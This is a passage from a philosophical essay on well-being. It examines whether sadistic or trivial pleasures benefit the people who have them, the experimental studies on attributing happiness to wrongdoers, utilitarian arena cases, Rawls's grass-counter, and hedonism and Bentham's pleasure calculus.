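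Heathwood answers Moore and Feldman by accepting that the terrorist is well off but denying that anything else follows. The terrorist's life may still be dreadful by the standards of virtue, dignity or achievement. Heathwood adds that part of what outrages us is that such a horrible person is doing so well. As with the unrepentant murderer's happiness, this injustice exists only if the man benefits.

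Someone who thinks cruel pleasures are worthless can reply that the case involves another injustice, since the terrorist goes unpunished while children suffer. To remove that injustice, suppose the police catch him and he spends the rest of his life in prison, happily replaying the attacks in his mind. Many people would be angrier about this than about a miserable prisoner serving the same sentence. His lack of remorse may explain some of the anger, but the rest is hard to explain unless the happy prisoner is better off than the miserable one.

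Our reactions to such cases may also be poor evidence, as Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, argues. He is writing about what is good overall, but most of the distractions he describes could mislead us about well-being too. If we compare a man who tortures for pleasure with one who plays football for pleasure, we are also comparing a wrong act with an innocent one, and a victim with a willing opponent. Fletcher's comparison holds the act and the victim fixed:

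| | Torturer's pleasure | Victim's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Torture without enjoyment | 0 | −100 |
| Torture with enjoyment | 50 | −100 |

The victim must not be able to tell that the torturer is enjoying himself, since knowing this would probably make the ordeal worse. Fletcher also warns that being able to enjoy torture is such a dangerous trait that we easily move from condemning the trait to condemning the pleasure that goes with it.

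Torture also involves unnecessary pain. To remove that factor, Fletcher imagines a dentist who secretly enjoys his patients' pain but extracts every tooth as gently as he can, causing exactly as much pain as an ordinary dentist would. It is not obviously wrong to say that something good happens in the sadistic dentist's surgery that doesn't happen in the ordinary dentist's. Fletcher grants that some people will still prefer the ordinary dentist. His example shows at most that some malicious pleasures have value, and it does not show that the terrorist's pleasure is one of them.

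Law applies a similar method directly to well-being. To find out whether an enjoyment benefits someone, he compares two lives that differ only in whether they contain it. In his example, three people are near a public torture. A decent person sees it and feels sick, a sadist sees it and enjoys it, and a second sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the decent person is best off, because sadists cannot enjoy many of the things that make other people's lives go well. But that is equally true of both sadists, and only the first enjoyed the torture. Law reluctantly concludes that the first sadist is better off than the second.

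One objection is that watching may have made him more cruel, and so taken him further from the life he would be better off living. Law answers that we can suppose both men are already as hardened as people get. He might also hate himself afterwards, but presumably not all sadists do, and a pleasure that leads to misery can still be good in itself, like the thirsty man's drink from the polluted river. Geoffrey Scarre offered a deeper argument, that well-being requires self-respect, which requires respect for others. Law replies that a racist who is honest in business and kind to his family may have plenty of self-respect. Even if the racist would be better off with a deeper kind, he may still gain something from what he enjoys now.

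Playford (2018) replies to Law in *No, It Isn't* that we cannot judge the value of a pleasure without looking at its source. Playford holds that our capacity for pleasure works as it should when we enjoy good things and malfunctions when we enjoy evil ones. This explains why it is better to give to charity cheerfully than grudgingly, and why someone who has to kill a badly injured animal ought not to enjoy it. On this view, a sadist's pleasure is another bad thing besides the torture.

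This seems right as a judgement about how people should feel, but Law was asking what benefits them. Someone who finds funerals hilarious has a sense of humour that responds to the wrong things, but he may still enjoy himself more than the other mourners do. Playford must also claim that such a malfunction is bad for the person who has it. A perfectionist could make that claim, because perfectionists think that our good lies in developing and exercising human nature. Without perfectionism or a similar view, Playford has shown only that the sadist is defective, not that he gains nothing.

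An objective list theory has the same problem if it lists pleasure without restriction. It then implies, as hedonism does, that the sadist benefits from enjoying the torture. Playford makes this point about pluralists, who count pleasure as one good among several. The list theorist can say that the sadist is badly off on the whole, because he has no friendship or moral goodness, but she must still admit that his pleasure helps a little.

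An objective list theorist who counts pleasure as a good must restrict that entry to avoid admitting that cruelty benefits the person who enjoys it. Parfit's sample list places sadistic pleasure among the bad things. Robert Adams held that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, which rules out pleasure in malice. His view also seems to rule out small pleasures such as scratching an itch or throwing a ball of paper into a bin, which Law thinks clearly make a life very slightly better.

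Hedonists can restrict their theory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* notes that some of them accept that pleasure is good even when people take it in worthless or even bad things, while others complicate the theory to avoid this conclusion. Feldman developed a version in which the value of a pleasure depends on how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. According to Law, he argued only that hedonism can take this form, not that this version is true. It gives the verdict most people want about the terrorist, but so would any theory with a clause added for that purpose, and the clause needs support besides the cases that prompted it.

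### Do people call a contented wrongdoer happy?

Philosophers who deny that the wicked can flourish often suggest that ordinary thought supports their view. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether it does. In their first study, 593 people, including academics and experts on happiness, read short stories about a nurse, a janitor or an uncle. Every story described someone who nearly always feels good, rarely feels bad and is highly satisfied with life. In one version the nurse gives sick children vitamins, and in another she poisons them. Participants rated how much they agreed that the character "is happy", from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the character had the feelings described.

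People who read only one version gave the good characters an average of 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44. Those who read both, and so could see that only the morality differed, gave averages of 6.48 and 5.63. The experts on happiness gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Phillips and colleagues then tested whether the gap arises because people dislike attributing something good to someone bad. They first showed participants a video lecture that presented happiness as either beneficial or harmful. The lecture changed what participants thought of happiness but had no detectable effect on the gap between good and bad characters. In another study, a violent white supremacist received a higher average rating (5.74) than a shallow liar who uses people to get ahead (5.23), the opposite of what we would expect if dislike lowered the ratings.

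They also asked some people whether the character was happy and others whether the character felt good:

| | Good life | Bad life |
|---|---|---|
| "Is happy" | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| "Feels good" | 6.60 | 6.57 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral, so that being happy takes more than feeling good.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, interpret the same numbers differently. The bad characters' average rating of about 5.5 is well above the midpoint of 4, so participants on average still called them happy. Kneer and Haybron also reanalysed the answers of people who had read both versions and found that 67% had rated both characters the same, so a minority had produced the whole difference. Participants' comments suggest a reason for that difference. The bad janitor steals from students to buy alcohol, and some participants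 inferred that he was an alcoholic and therefore unhappy. About 80% rated the two nurses equally, compared with about 60% for the two janitors, although the bad nurse poisons children, which is far worse than theft.

Kneer and Haybron ran a new experiment with 164 people, using wrongs that the character's own society accepted. For example, a cruel slaveholder and a good doctor are both cheerful and untroubled and sleep well. The bad characters' happiness ratings averaged close to 6 out of 7, and about four in five participants rated the good and the bad character equally happy. Two further experiments, summarised by the Cognitive Science Society, tested the explanation directly. When the story stated that the bad person was at peace with himself, people judged him no less happy than the good one.

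This explanation also fits the results in the table above, since a person can feel good and still be troubled underneath. It seems the better explanation, because most people apparently doubt that the wicked are at peace and will call them happy once that doubt is gone. This makes it harder to claim that Heathwood's and Law's verdict conflicts with common sense. It does not prove that the terrorist is well off, since "happy" may describe only a state of mind and most people could be mistaken.

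### The arena

If cruelty can benefit the cruel, there may be enough of them to outweigh the victim. Justice with Michael Sandel's *Thrown To The Lions* (2011), a discussion question from a Harvard course, takes the Romans who threw Christians to lions and asks whether a utilitarian could condemn this if enough spectators greatly enjoyed it. Let the victim lose 1,000 units of well-being and let each spectator gain 1. With *n* spectators, the total changes by

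*n* − 1,000.

With 1,000 spectators, the killing leaves the total unchanged, and with 1,001 it raises the total by one unit. The Colosseum held perhaps 50,000 people, which would make the change +49,000. If we think the victim's loss should be larger, that only increases the number of spectators needed for the total to rise.

A utilitarian can accept the result and reply that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and that we already let small benefits to many people outweigh deaths, as when we allow driving for convenience. But Law thinks the problem arises even with a single sadist, because a utilitarian counts his pleasure in favour of the torture. The crowd only makes this easier to see. On the utilitarian's view, torture for one sadist's pleasure would still be wrong, but it would be slightly closer to permissible if he enjoyed it more.

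R.M. Hare's defence of utilitarianism relied more on how the world works. He argued that people who calculate case by case make mistakes and favour themselves, so they do better to follow firm general principles, including one against cruelty. Those principles are suited to the cases we are likely to meet, and they can be good principles even though they may lead to the wrong answer in a case a philosopher invents. A public killing also does harm that the simple sum leaves out. If a million residents of the city each lose 0.05 units from fear of being next, the total falls by 50,000 units, from +49,000 to −1,000. Even ignoring this fear, a chariot race that hurts nobody is better than the lions if each of the 50,000 spectators gains more than 0.98 units from it.

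These are good reasons for a real city to close its arena, but they depend on the figures. If the victims all come from a despised minority, the other residents have nothing to fear, and a crowd that has grown used to killing may find racing dull. The prisoners would then lose their protection because of what other people feel.

A different response is to change how much the spectators' gains count. Harsanyi, in his 1977 essay "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", which Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, included in their collection, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility altogether. An adjustment for desert can instead reduce the gains or turn them into losses. Feldman's version makes the adjustment within well-being, so a spectator benefits less, or not at all, because killing doesn't deserve to be enjoyed. Heathwood prefers to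 leave well-being alone and suggests that how good the world is may depend on whether people deserve the well-being they have, and perhaps on whether it comes from a base source. Either way, we can multiply each spectator's unit by some weight:

| Weight on each spectator's gain | 1,001 spectators | 50,000 spectators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full value) | +1 | +49,000 |
| 0.1 (heavy discount) | −899.9 | +4,000 |
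| 0 (Harsanyi's exclusion) | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| −0.5 (the enjoyment makes things worse) | −1,500.5 | −26,000 |

Discounting the spectators' satisfaction only raises the number of spectators needed to justify the killing, to 10,001 at a weight of 0.1. At a weight of zero, no number of spectators could justify it, but only a negative weight fits Broad's view that malice is worse the more people enjoy it.

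Even giving cruel pleasures a weight of zero may not protect the victim, because not everyone in the crowd need be malicious. Many may have come for the excitement and the company, and would have been just as pleased if the lions had fought each other. If 0.9 of each person's unit is innocent in this way, excluding the malicious 0.1 still leaves 45,000 − 1,000 = +44,000. T.M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case without malice. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are enjoying. Most people think we should rescue him at once. Excluding malice from the arena case answers the objection to counting cruel pleasures, but not the objection to adding up small gains until they outweigh one person's agony.

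The textbook chapter *Utilitarianism* presents the arena as an objection about individual rights. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that principles of justice take priority over any sum of satisfactions. In his view, a person who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, because it requires breaking principles he would have agreed to under fair conditions. If we extend this argument to the arena, it applies to the innocent thrill-seeker as well as the sadist, because the enjoyment of both requires the killing.

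Amartya Sen made a related point in "Utilitarianism and Welfarism" (1979). He compared two ways of helping a hungry person at the expense of someone well fed. In one, the hungry person gets some of the other's food. In the other, he stays hungry but, being a sadist, is allowed to torture the well-fed man. Sen chose the numbers so that each person ends up with the same well-being either way. A welfarist must therefore rank the two outcomes as equally good, although nearly everyone would support the transfer and condemn the torture. Sen concluded that we need to know more than how well off people are to judge an outcome. He later proposed counting rights violations among the things that make an outcome bad, rather than treating rights as absolute. This allows a right to be overridden when enough is at stake, but we then need to explain why entertainment never justifies overriding it.

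### Can a theory of preferences leave some of them out?

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadistic preferences is awkward because he defines a person's good by that person's own preferences. He asked what argument a critic could offer Peter, who chose history over mathematics, and a sadist can ask the same question about his own preference.

Harsanyi set aside mistaken and spurious preferences, but neither category covers every sadist. Some preferences are mistaken, like Ron's for the wrong medicine, and some cruelty does depend on ignorance. Scarre thought that a racist who could imagine other people's lives from the inside would find better ways to treat them. But a sadist may understand his victim's pain very well, and enjoy it more for that reason. Spurious preferences come from compulsion or self-deception, like a neurotic's desire to keep washing his hands. Some sadists may be compulsive, but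 Feldman's terrorist could be calm and could endorse his way of life on reflection.

Another idea is to exclude desires by their form instead of their content. Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished preferences about what a person gets for himself from external preferences, which are about what others get. If we count the wish that some group should do badly, that group's interests receive less weight merely because other people dislike it, which seems unfair by utilitarians' own standard of counting everyone equally. A rule against counting external preferences looks neutral because it does not mention cruelty, but it also excludes a mother's wish that her son do well. And it does not exclude the desire of the Roman who wants an exciting afternoon for himself and does not care who dies to provide it.

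We might instead exclude any desire for someone else's desires to go unsatisfied. That would exclude the sadist's desire, but also a chess player's desire to beat an opponent and a parent's desire for a terrorist to fail. To count the parent's desire but not the terrorist's, we have to say that the terrorist is wrong to want what he wants. We can't establish that from how strong, well informed or widely shared the two desires are.

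Harsanyi's own reason was openly moral. He held that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but his malicious preferences don't count in deciding what the community should aim at. Harsanyi can therefore keep his theory of well-being and agree that the sadist's preferences determine what is good for the sadist, while denying that they give the rest of us any reason to help him. This also fits Heathwood's view that the terrorist has a reason to do what he does, though other people need not have a reason to help him.

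Goodwill less clearly supports the exclusion. If we wish the sadistic dentist well, we seem to have some reason to be glad that he enjoys his work, provided that his patients suffer no more because of it. Goodwill towards the patients explains why we must not let him hurt them for fun, but not why we should disregard his pleasure when it does them no extra harm. Harsanyi may still be right to exclude it, but he would then need a principle about how people may regard one another, which he cannot get by adding up their preferences.

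## Can a life spent on trivial desires be a good life?

Some desires seem not worth having even though satisfying them hurts nobody, so a rule against malice doesn't exclude them. The standard example comes from the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), which describes a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent, has unusual skills, and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. He gets what he wants nearly every day, so desire theory implies that his life is going very well, but many people think he is wasting it.

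### A man who knows what he is doing

Nothing in the story suggests that the grass-counter is missing a fact, so informed-desire theorists have little reason to hope that he would lose interest if he knew more. In the version in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life*, he accepts that nobody is interested in his totals and that they are of no use. Bruckner (2016) points out in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that the people in such examples value something the critic considers worthless, and that they don't value it out of ignorance. More facts would therefore not change the desire. Stipulating that a fully informed person would want something better relies on a view about what is worth wanting.

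Rawls thought that counting grass was good for this man. On his account, a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose if she foresaw the future accurately and imagined it fully. To explain what such plans usually contain, he adds a psychological generalisation, the Aristotelian Principle, according to which people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy this more as the abilities grow or the activity becomes more complex. So someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. The grass-counter is an exception, and Rawls uses him to show that the account of a person's good would still hold even if the principle were false.

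Rawls grants that we would first look for another explanation, for example that the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy only counting, and there is no feasible way to change him, a rational plan for him will centre on counting. Rawls concludes that counting is then good for him.

Those two conditions make the conclusion easier to accept. If a man can enjoy nothing but counting blades of grass, even a firm believer in objective goods might advise him to count them. But the best life open to him need not be a good one, and Rawls allows for this. He says that a rational plan may not be good "judged absolutely", and that someone can regret the circumstances that left him nothing better without regretting that he followed the plan. He also thinks our sense of our own worth depends partly on having a plan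 that fits the Aristotelian Principle, so the grass-counter may lack one of the usual supports of self-respect.

Desire theorists have more trouble if we drop both conditions. Suppose the man knows he could have had an equally satisfying life as a research mathematician but prefers the lawns. The actual-desire theory implies that the two lives would be equally good for him.

### Mud, Tolstoy and radios

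The grass-counter enjoys counting, so we can at least see what he gets out of it. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud, we cannot see what appeals to him, and it would not help much if he told us that the mud would give him pleasure. Anscombe said that if a man wanted a pin for the pleasure of it, we would ask for some account that made the pleasure at least dimly plausible.

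Susan Wolf mentions a person who makes handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. This project takes years of careful work and keeps the copyist in daily contact with a great novel. If it still seems pointless, then neither effort nor a connection with something excellent is enough to make an activity worthwhile. Medieval monks also copied books by hand, but people needed their copies.

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any switched-off radio he sees. He doesn't do it to hear music or news. Quinn thought this state would give him no reason to turn on radios. If he is right, it is hard to see how turning them on could benefit him. His example raises the question of whether a mere tendency to do something is a desire in the sense that matters.

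Lukas points out that any one odd desire counts for very little, but, as Bruckner notes, this does not address the case of someone who has built his whole life around counting grass.

### What does "pointless" mean?

Heathwood remarks that an afternoon spent throwing a ball against a wall is quaint, while a lifetime of it is pathetic. Both seem pointless, but it is hard to say what "pointless" means here. An activity can be pointless because it fails to achieve its purpose, like bailing out a boat with a sieve. The grass-counter's activity isn't pointless in this way, because he has no purpose beyond the counting itself.

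Playing the piano, collecting stamps and climbing rocks are morally neutral, but few people call them pointless. So moral neutrality doesn't explain why counting grass would be pointless. Nor does a lack of fun, since the man who counts grass enjoys it.

A better suggestion is that counting grass lacks excellence, and that human beings, who have dignity and worth, ought to spend their lives on excellent things. Heathwood has some sympathy with this, but he replies that excellence and well-being are separate scales for rating a life. The grass-counter's life rates very low for excellence and achievement, which explains why we find it lacking, but it can still be going well for him. Heathwood adds that we would probably harm the man if we stopped him from counting grass.

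That last point does not settle much, because people who reject desire theory can agree with it. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, thinks that satisfying a desire for mud, grass-counting or switched-on radios does not in itself benefit a person, but that any pleasure they take in it does. So he too can say that we would harm the man by fencing off the parks. He disagrees with Heathwood about whether achievement belongs on a separate scale. Much as Law did with cruel enjoyment, he compares two lives that differ only in how much significant achievement they contain, and judges that the one with more is better for the person who lives it. He argues that extra pleasure or friendship can't explain this, since people often give up both to achieve something, and some never learn that they succeeded.

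A defender of separate scales will say that we are mistaking a difference in achievement for a difference in well-being. Hooker's "sympathy test" can check this. It makes sense to feel sorry for someone for lacking something only if we believe that having it would have been good for her. We feel sorry for people who never achieve anything significant and have nothing else to make up for it. We do not generally feel sorry for people for failing to live morally good lives, even when we care about them enough that blaming them would not stop us from feeling sorry for them. The test therefore supports Heathwood's separation of virtue from well-being, but counts against his separation of achievement from well-being.

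How much our pity for the grass-counter counts depends on what we are imagining when we feel it. We easily feel sorry for him because we picture ourselves on the lawn, where most of us would be bored and lonely within a day. Much of the pity goes away once we remember that he is never bored and doesn't miss company. Most people probably still feel some, and Heathwood has to say that it is misplaced.

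### What parents want for a child

*Inducing Desire Satisfactions* (2008), a blog post, argues that if what matters is having satisfied desires of any kind, someone could make you better off by giving you a strong desire to count grass and access to a lawn. Its answer is that we want the particular things we now want, which is different from wanting to have some satisfied desires or other. In the comments, one person observes that parents do say they want their children to get whatever the children want, and that someone who has no idea what she will want in retirement still hopes to get it. Another later asks whether any parent would let a mad scientist turn a child into a supremely satisfied grass-counter.

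Nearly all parents would turn the scientist down, but perhaps not because counting grass is trivial, since they would also refuse if he offered to turn a girl who loves football into a satisfied cellist. The discussion suggests this is because we want the people we care about to do well by the goals they have, and we expect their later desires to grow out of those goals, which a desire made in a laboratory would not do.

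To test the effect of triviality alone, suppose the parents of a newborn girl, who has no goals yet, can choose between two upbringings. One will make her a contented grass-counter, and the other a botanist who makes important discoveries about grasses. Either way, she will have the same health, number of friends and enjoyment, and her desires will be equally well satisfied. Most parents would choose the botanist without hesitation.

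Heathwood can accept this. He writes that we want those we love to be good people and to achieve worthwhile goals, as well as to be well off. The parents may object that they chose for their daughter's sake. He can answer that parents also want a child to be honest, and want it for her sake, without believing that honesty will always make her better off. So the choice shows that parents want something for a child besides satisfied desires, but it does not prove that the grass-counter is worse off.

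Critics may suspect that Heathwood is protecting his theory by treating every defect in a life as a lack of something other than well-being, such as virtue, excellence, dignity or achievement. They may ask what well-being is if it is separate from all of these. He answers that writers on the subject, including critics of desire theory, routinely distinguish well-being from these things. Well-being still provides reasons, and the man has a reason to count because counting is good for him. The theory could also still be refuted, as the problem of remote desires shows.

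T.M. Scanlon doubts that moral philosophy needs the notion of well-being. He argues, among other things, that well-being ought to mark out a range of goods within which a person can give up one for another without making a sacrifice, and that no such range exists. Crisp replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that giving blood feels to him like a small sacrifice, while going to the dentist feels like weighing some of his own pains against others. A composer might give up ten comfortable years to write a great symphony. If achievement is part of well-being, she is like the dental patient, and if it is not, she seems more like the blood donor. A desire theorist can say that she is like the patient if she wants the symphony badly enough. But then the benefit comes from her wanting it, and a man who wanted just as badly to count every blade of grass in Hyde Park would gain as much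 from finishing.

The separate-scales reply therefore defends desire theory only as a theory of well-being. If the grass-counter's life lacks something important that has nothing to do with his desires, then part of what we value in a life has a basis other than desire. Welfarists can hardly use the reply, because they would have to say that a lack of excellence is regrettable only if it makes somebody worse off. Heathwood is not committed to this, since he thinks that a pointless source of well-being, like a base one, may affect how good the world is.

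### Being drawn to something

A desire theorist can limit which desires count toward well-being instead of accepting that every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing to go for a walk when he gets a note from a depressed friend. With a sinking heart, he goes to see the friend. Because he goes freely, he must in some sense want to visit his friend more than he wants to walk. But only the walk appeals to him. On Heathwood's revised theory, only genuine attraction affects well-being, and the strength of a desire is the strength of the attraction.

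Heathwood's distinction excludes the desires of Quinn's man, who turns on radios without any enthusiasm. It also helps in quite different cases, which makes it less suspect. In an example of Fred Feldman's, Lois is visiting a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she agrees. If we measure desires by what people would choose, she has just acquired and satisfied a desire not to be eaten, one of the strongest desires of her day. But she never felt in any danger, and her day is no better for it. Heathwood can explain this because she feels no enthusiasm about not being eaten.

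Heathwood's view has a difficult consequence for a being that pursues goals but is never attracted to anything. Suppose it plays chess superbly and always tries to win, but takes no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. Heathwood holds that winning does it no good, and that nothing else could either. He thinks we resist this only because we imagine somebody like Spock from *Star Trek*, who seems detached but does care about things. This is plausible, and it makes the theory fit the resonance constraint better, since a person can pursue something that doesn't appeal to her. But the distinction between pursuit and attraction doesn't exclude the grass-counter, because he loves counting.

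### Being able to explain the appeal

Bruckner adds a different condition. Satisfying a desire benefits a person if and only if she could, when asked, describe what she wants in a way that lets other people understand what she sees in it, even if they do not share the desire. He applies this to ordinary desires as well as strange ones. A woman who wants to watch the sunset might say that the colours are gorgeous or that it is a pleasant end to a hectic day. Bruckner concludes that watching the sunset does not benefit her if she can say only that she was brought up to do it and that it has become a habit.

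The grass-counter can pass this test. He might say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that it has taught him to appreciate how the blades differ. Someone could want a saucer of mud because he enjoys its contours, as other people enjoy a landscape carved by glaciers. But the description must be true. Sunsets aren't loud, so nobody benefits from watching one for its loudness. It must also be clear how the description could be true. "It's relaxing" is enough to explain counting grass, but much more would be needed to explain operating a jackhammer.

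| What he wants | Benefits him if attraction is enough | Benefits him if he must explain the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| To turn on radios, with no interest in doing so | No | No |
| To copy *War and Peace*, purely from habit | No | No |
| To own goat hooves, which he loves but can say nothing for | Yes | No |
| To have a saucer of mud, for its contours | Yes | Yes |
| To count grass, because it is soothing | Yes | Yes |

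The two conditions disagree about enthusiasts who cannot explain themselves. Bruckner imagines a woman who wants to walk on the beach but cannot say why, and cannot even agree when we suggest that she finds it relaxing. He concludes that the walk isn't good for her. That is hard to believe if she looks forward to it all day, and it is not obvious why her good should depend on how well she can describe it. (He does not apply the condition to infants, or to adults who can never give such descriptions.)

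Bruckner answers that describing the appeal of something justifies wanting it, and doesn't merely explain how the desire arose. But if he means a real justification, we need a standard for what justifies a desire, and his examples rely heavily on pleasure, beauty and challenge, which are the sort of things people put on objective lists. Bruckner denies that he is covertly relying on such a list. He points out that someone who microwaves cats because he despises them can make that desire comprehensible too, and no objective list theorist would call it worthwhile. This example separates his view from objective list theories, but it also shows that his condition excludes very little.

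A referee for the paper objected that critics understand the grass-counter, since he obviously enjoys himself, but still think counting grass is a waste of time. Bruckner replies that an activity full of beauty or delight is not a waste of time, and that anyone who simply assumes it is worthless gives the desire theorist no argument to answer. His demand for an argument is reasonable, and critics have to meet it.

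### Chess, stamps and grass

Critics need to explain what is wrong with counting grass that isn't wrong with other hobbies, or they are only expressing their own tastes. Heathwood strengthens this charge of snobbery with a case that lasts only an hour. He imagines himself enjoying the Muzak in a dentist's waiting room while his twin, sitting next to him, listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. They want to hear their music equally strongly and enjoy it equally. The Mozart may be better music, but critics would have to explain why that makes the hour better for the twin. Heathwood agrees that acquiring refined tastes can benefit people, since Muzak soon gets boring and they may want fine things more intensely. But someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets may be better off with cheap tastes.

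Complexity might distinguish chess from counting grass, but it is less useful for distinguishing stamp collecting, which can be quite simple. According to Rawls, people can also find ways to make almost any activity more intricate, as a prisoner in a cell might do with his daily routine. The grass-counter could record species, compare sampling methods and predict how shade affects density. Few people would then call his work pointless, but he might find all this extra work a distraction from counting.

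Judging desires by their difficulty gives odder results. Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in holding that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones, which ranks chess above noughts and crosses. But accurately counting every blade of grass in a large park would take many years and extraordinary concentration, and copying out *War and Peace* is surely harder than collecting stamps. Hooker also ranks broad, explanatory knowledge above isolated facts, such as the batting averages of mediocre players in one month long ago. The number of blades in a lawn is an isolated fact, but so is much of what a stamp collector knows.

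Perhaps the important difference is that chess players and stamp collectors share their hobbies with other people. If thousands of people took up grass-counting and held championships, it would look less peculiar, but the counting itself probably wouldn't become more worthwhile. If the man's life improved, it would likely be because he had made friends.

A critic can escape the charge of snobbery by admitting that there is nothing wrong with counting grass. A woman who has close friends and interesting work, and who counts the grass in her garden on Sunday mornings, does not seem badly off. The trouble with the grass-counter's life may be how much else it leaves out. This criticism applies just as much to someone who cares about nothing but chess. The critic must also argue that friendship or knowledge would benefit a man who has tried them and does not want them.

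## Is happiness a firmer basis than desire?

Hedonists can agree that the grass-counter's life is good for him, but they would say it is good because he enjoys it, not because he wants it. If he stopped enjoying the counting but still wanted to do it, a hedonist would say it no longer did him any good. On this view, his desires matter only as a guide to what he will enjoy.

Like Heathwood, hedonists doubt that the things on objective lists, such as friends, knowledge and achievements, benefit a woman who is quite unimpressed by having them. They conclude that such things are good for most of us only because most of us enjoy them. But the example supports a weaker, hybrid theory equally well. On this theory, every benefit has to include enjoyment, but an enjoyed friendship is worth more than the enjoyment alone. It too implies that the woman doesn't benefit, because she doesn't enjoy what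 she has.

Hedonists have a stronger case when it comes to pain. When someone steps barefoot on a tack, the way the pain feels seems enough to explain why it is bad, without a theory of desire or human nature. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an argument from how things feel can show that pleasure is enough to make something good and pain enough to make it bad, but not that nothing else is good or bad.

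Epicurus, Bentham and Mill argued instead that only pleasure is good for people because it is the only thing they want for its own sake. Almost all philosophers now reject this argument, including most hedonists. Heathwood adds that even if people did want only pleasure, the argument would undermine hedonism. It assumes that nothing is good for a person unless she wants it for its own sake, and anyone who assumes that has already accepted a desire theory.

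### What is pleasure?

Bentham's measure of how good a pleasure is in itself comes to

*value = intensity × duration*,

and pains count in the same way with a minus sign. A pleasure of intensity 4 that lasts half an hour is worth 4 × 30 = 120, while one of intensity 10 that lasts ten minutes is worth 100. (Bentham also listed other features, such as how certain a pleasure is and whether it will lead to more, but these help a legislator predict the effects of a law.) The source of the pleasure makes no difference. Prejudice apart, Bentham wrote, the simple game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry.

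To use the formula, we need to know what can be more or less intense. One answer is that pleasure is a distinctive feeling, like a taste, which eating chocolate, falling in love and solving a puzzle all produce. C.D. Broad thought that we cannot define this feeling but are perfectly familiar with it. Henry Sidgwick looked for it in his own experience and could not find it. Crisp defends a version of the feeling account by comparing pleasures to colours, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and the Good* explains. Just as red and blue are different ways of being coloured, very different experiences might all be ways of feeling good.

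The other answer is that an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it for the way it feels. This explains why pleasures are so varied, since people can like almost anything. It also avoids a problem with treating pleasure as just a feeling. A creature could have that feeling without being drawn to it at all, and hedonists would have to say that the feeling benefits the creature anyway, which violates the resonance constraint as much as any objective list does.

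If pleasure depends on liking, hedonism looks like a desire theory. Heathwood (2006) argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that the best versions of the two are the same theory. By his definition, a person is pleased that something is so if and only if she wants it to be so for its own sake and, at the same time, believes that it is so.

Three of his examples show how the definition works. He wanted a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, got some, and hated it. Once he was tasting it, he no longer wanted to, so the definition doesn't imply that he enjoyed it. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he hadn't wanted a massage beforehand, but he wanted it as soon as it began. He flosses his teeth without pleasure because he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth.

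If Heathwood is right, adding up a person's pleasures by their intensity, as a hedonist would, is the same calculation as adding up the desires she believes are satisfied. The standard desire theory instead counts the desires that are actually satisfied. For a time, Al Gore was delighted because he mistakenly believed he had won the 2000 presidential election. On the standard theory his desire to win was frustrated, while on Heathwood's he was doing well until he heard the news.

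The definition has trouble with depression. A depressed mother may want her children to be safe, know that they are, and feel nothing. A defender could reply that she is no longer attracted to the idea of their safety, even though she would still do anything to protect them. That may be true, but then the attraction she has lost looks very much like the capacity to be pleased, and we could just as well explain attraction in terms of pleasure as the reverse.

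If pleasure depends on liking, happiness can shift with a person's attitudes much as desire satisfaction does. But happiness is steadier in one way, because even if the thirsty man is wrong about what is in the river, he is unlikely to be wrong about whether he is enjoying the drink.

### The oyster

Under Bentham's formula, a faint pleasure can make up for its weakness by lasting longer. In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (Crisp 1997), an angel offers a soul waiting to be born the life of either the composer Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes.

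Suppose a human life lasts eighty years and contains a net 100 units of pleasure a year, or 8,000 in all. An oyster that gains *r* units a year passes that total after 8,000 ÷ *r* years.

| Oyster's pleasure per year | Years needed to equal the human life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000,000 |

If total happiness determines how good a life is, an oyster with any steady level of happiness above zero will have a better life than a human if it lives long enough. Making the oyster less happy or the human happier only increases the time required. Yet many people say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

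Heathwood observes that this is a problem for nearly everyone. Any plausible theory gives some value to harmless physical pleasure, and if it simply adds values up, enough oyster pleasure will outweigh friendship, knowledge and any other goods the theory lists. The actual-desire theory has the same result if the oyster faintly likes what it feels at each moment. J.M.E. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, described a life of this kind in 1927 and accepted that it would be the better one.

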